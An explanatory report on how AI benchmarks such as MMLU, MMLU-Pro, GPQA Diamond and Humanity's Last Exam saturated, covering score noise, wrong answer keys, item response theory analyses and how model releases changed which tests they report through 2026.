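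That example also shows how few questions still separate the best models. Two models' scores can differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 5% of the exam, the gap can't exceed five points and will usually be much smaller. The noise also shrinks, to about 0.2 points, so a careful test could still detect a one-point lead. But more careful testing won't produce a large gap between models that are nearly equal on these subjects.

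Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.4 points on the 5-shot test. The press treated this as a win, as in Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* (2024), but two equally good models would differ by at least that much roughly a third of the time. Claude's 3.1-point lead over Gemini Ultra on the same test is too large to attribute to chance.

### What a single total hides

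Two models with the same total can be good at different things. Paquin and Jain looked for this in the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its basic form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

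where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

They then gave each model two abilities, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. The version with two abilities predicted the answers they had held back better, so the difference between the abilities seems to be real. It is also tiny, since the improvement in prediction, spread over about 700,000 answers, came to very little for each.

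Even so, ranking by the total can mislead someone who needs a model for STEM. Only 22% of MMLU's questions are in STEM subjects, so the total mostly reflects other subjects. Of the 50 best models by total score, 11 were outside the top 50 for STEM, while only four were outside the top 50 for the other subjects. On this reading, a buyer who wants a model for engineering should use the STEM score instead of the total.

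The other reading is that any smaller set of subjects would reshuffle the ranking about as much as STEM does. Paquin and Jain tested this. Random sets of questions, equal in number to those in STEM, displaced 14.4% of the top 50. Drawing whole subjects instead displaced 22.4%, practically the same as STEM. They therefore treat the 22% as a practical drawback, not as proof that STEM is a separate ability. Some of the reshuffling is noise, since near-identical copies of the same model could land as many as 23 places apart in the STEM ranking.

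Both readings can be right. The total score is a poor guide to which model is best in any particular field, but MMLU still measures something close to one general ability across this population. The paper also concludes that MMLU mainly tests factual recall. That conclusion is less secure because it relies on STEM questions as a stand-in for reasoning. College biology requires a lot of recall, and MMLU's designers left formal logic, which requires reasoning, out of STEM.

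None of the 1,000 models was a closed frontier model. They ranged from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion, and almost any two abilities will rise together over so wide a range. The link between STEM and other subjects could well be weaker among a few top models with similar total scores. One hint of this in the paper is Qwen2-72B, a strong model from Alibaba whose STEM ability was well ahead of its ability in other subjects.

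### Does saturation mean the task is solved?

MMLU can still separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a defect in itself. If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, models that bunch near its ceiling may have mastered that ability. Scores can also bunch because the test is too coarse to show the remaining differences. Their saturation index can't distinguish these cases because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%.

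The count of faulty questions in MMLU gives an independent ceiling on scores, and o3's 93% is close to it. Under the one-third assumption, o3 answered about 97% of the sound questions correctly, which can fairly be called near-mastery of MMLU's questions as a whole.

The case was weaker for the models of 2024. On the questions that Gema and colleagues identified as sound, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98% in human sexuality and 96% in logical fallacies, but 77% in professional law and 73% in college chemistry. The last two scores rest on only about 80 questions each, but they are too low to be explained by chance. A total near 90% combined near-perfect scores in some subjects with much lower scores in others.

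A claim of mastery should therefore hold in each subject. It should also hold on new questions at the same level, written after the model's training ended, since a model may score well on a public exam partly from memory. Even then, the claim would cover only choosing among four given answers. Choosing the right answer to a question about contract law takes some legal knowledge, but a lawyer also has to find out the facts and work out which law applies, and MMLU's questions supply most of that information.

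## What replaced MMLU in model releases, and have the new tests lasted longer?

Developers replaced MMLU with three harder exams. MMLU-Pro (2024) offers more options per question, GPQA Diamond (2023) uses science questions that skilled non-experts struggle to answer even with web access, and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2025), includes only questions that leading models got wrong. It took more than three years for any model to score 90% on MMLU, but about a year and a half on MMLU-Pro and about two years on GPQA Diamond. HLE's makers released a smaller, refined version after twenty months.

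### Three ways to make an exam harder

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang et al., 2024) raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten and added harder college-level problems. The full test has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026). GPT-4o led its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro.

The extra options explain little of that wider gap. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest:

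Four options: score = k + (1 − k)/4

Ten options: score = k + (1 − k)/10

If two models differ by one point in k, their scores differ by 0.75 points with four options and 0.9 points with ten. The extra options widen the gap by a fifth, far less than ninefold. Real models also rule out implausible options before they guess, which is harder with ten, but most of the widening probably comes from the questions themselves. Many need several steps of reasoning, which models have to write out to do well.

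Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, though they spent over half an hour on each question, on average, with free use of the web. Guessing would have given 25%. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) also gives the 34% figure. The best GPT-4 set-up scored 39%. Developers usually quote the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both specialist testers answered correctly and most of the people from other fields missed.

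Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, is also an author of HLE. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that built HLE with the data company Scale AI. He has said the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests such as MMLU were too easy.

Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, and a $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best ones. As the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), each question was first tried on a panel of models that included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed in some 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then narrowed these down. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last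 Exam* page describes a test of 3,000 questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500 after checking for errors and for questions that a web search could answer.

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. HLE has no human baseline like GPQA's, and no one could be an expert in all of its hundred or more subjects.

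When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low partly by design, because both models were used to select the questions. Models that weren't used this way are a fairer guide to the test's difficulty, and they also scored low. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini on the same subset.

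### How MMLU left the release tables

Anthropic included GPQA alongside MMLU in its benchmark table for Claude 3 in March 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU and 50.4% on GPQA Diamond, so the newer test had far more room for improvement. When Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, it listed GPQA Diamond first in the table and replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro.

Other companies switched at different times. In March 2025, Google's table for Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with HLE, on which the model scored 18.8% without tools. The only version of MMLU in the table was a translated one. A month later, OpenAI still reported an MMLU score for GPT-4.1, which got 90.2%.

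By August 2026, MMLU had disappeared from the releases of top models. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no MMLU score for any of four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

Agarwal and Jain warn that an omission doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may leave out a test to save money or to present a model in a better light. Saturation can't explain, for example, why Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test where the best score Agarwal and Jain found was 73%. It is the more likely reason for omitting MMLU, because earlier models had already come close to the highest score that its faulty answer key allows.

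Developers still report MMLU when a score near 90% is newsworthy. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model trained with government-funded computing power, has a reported score of 90.6%, above Gemini Ultra's disputed record. Agarwal and Jain list the same model at 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.1% for GPT-5.6, and at 11.2% on HLE with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. A developer that reported only MMLU would therefore appear to have caught up with the leaders.

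Developers of open-weight models also use MMLU to test base models, which have finished their first round of training but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The 5-shot test suits base models because it needs no written reply. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot reported a score of 87.8% for the base version of its Kimi K2 model.

Among the leading companies, translated versions of MMLU have stayed in use longest. OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU into 14 languages for MMMLU, and Global-MMLU covers 42. BharatGen, an Indian consortium, reports a Hindi MMLU score for its model Param2. These tests can show whether a model loses knowledge when the language changes, which the English score can't. But a translation keeps the errors in the original answer key unless someone corrects them first.

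### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Like MMLU, HLE has some wrong answer keys, and the way its makers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They kept only questions that AI models failed. A model that solves a question correctly is still marked wrong if the key is wrong, so nearly every question with a wrong key passed this filter, while sound questions passed only if they were hard for the models.

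The numbers from HLE's first stage show how strong this effect could be. If the 70,000 attempts were separate questions and 3% had wrong keys, that would be 2,100 faulty questions. If all of those passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained, so the error rate would have risen more than fivefold before any human reviewer saw the questions. GPQA Diamond's selection rule has the opposite effect because it requires two specialists to agree with a question's key.

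In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found published evidence against 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test, according to a quote in the post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

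HLE's organisers reported lower figures. From a sample of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set, give or take about five points. On health, biology and chemistry questions, they found about 18% when several reviewers discussed each case, and 25% when they counted every answer that at least one reviewer disputed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it counts as wrong. Some HLE questions also draw on a contributor's unpublished lab experience, which a literature search can't confirm or refute.

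The most thorough correction of HLE so far is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which outside experts checked each question and leading models made eight attempts at it. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up about three-quarters of HLE, but they can't all be counted as wrong. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and the uncertain group includes questions in fields the team had no reliable way to check.

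Their results do allow an estimate of the share of questions with a fault that could affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the set (9.95/38.0). Gemini 3 Pro's results give the same share. This is an upper estimate of the share with serious errors, because some changes only fixed notation.

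Models helped to check answers and suggest repairs, so some new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions. One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original key gave a rate slightly below 1, because rounding differences in the hardware change the probabilities a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical answer, though an engineer could defend either.

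The corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's top score from 40.4% to 48.2% but didn't change the order of the models. As with MMLU, the faulty questions distorted the scores more than the ranking.

In September 2026, HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original HLE, because the two tests use different sets of questions.

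### How long the new tests lasted

The table shows how quickly scores rose. A dash means the source doesn't make clear whether the model could use tools such as web search or a code interpreter.

| Test | Date | Model | Score (%) | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Jun 2024 | GPT-4o | 72.6 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | Around Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90.1 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | – |
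| GPQA Diamond | Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1 | – |
| HLE | Jan 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | No |
| HLE | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | No |
| HLE | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | – |
| HLE | Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 64.7 | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2 | – |

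The August 2026 figures are the best that Agarwal and Jain found among their four leading models. The May 2026 figure comes from Scale AI's leaderboard, as copied in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress on that leaderboard was a little slower than they expected.

Tools make the HLE scores hard to compare. The organisers removed questions that a search could easily answer, but a model with web access can still look up rare facts and run calculations. The exam is also public, so the model may find the answers online unless the tester blocks the pages that contain them. Some of the rise from 46.4% to 64.7% may come from the tools rather than a better model.

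GPQA Diamond also has too few questions to separate models with similar scores. With 198 questions, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so two models need to differ by nearly five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On MMLU, a difference of 0.7 points is enough. GPQA Diamond was useful when the best models were far apart on it, but now that they are close together, it separates them less well than MMLU would. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, which is enough to put Fable 5.2 clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra but not to separate Astra from Gemini 4 Neon.

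Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped the exams from its main index in stages. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, which top models had largely mastered, but kept GPQA Diamond and HLE. By October 2026, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed all three as legacy tests. Version 5.0 has nine tests, none of them multiple-choice. Six let the model use tools, and together they count for 70% of the total. HLE-Diamond, run without tools, counts for 10%. The company still runs a short version of Global-MMLU outside the index.

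GPQA and HLE aged quickly even though experts helped make them, probably because models improved much faster after 2023 than in MMLU's first years. These shorter lifespans don't show that the new exams were badly designed. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written or selected by experts resist saturation better, while keeping the test questions private makes little difference. The expert-made tests in their sample also differed in age from the others, which may account for part of the result.

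### Hard exams and easy questions

Even an exam on which the best models still score well below 100% can't show whether a model gets easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Most of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent prompts all right about 88.5% of the time. The drop still matters in practice, because someone who gives a model four routine jobs needs all four done properly.

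Tasks that depend on visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Extra reasoning helps much less with these tasks than with text. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are text-only, and only about 14% of HLE's questions include an image, so a model can do very well on these exams and still make such mistakes.
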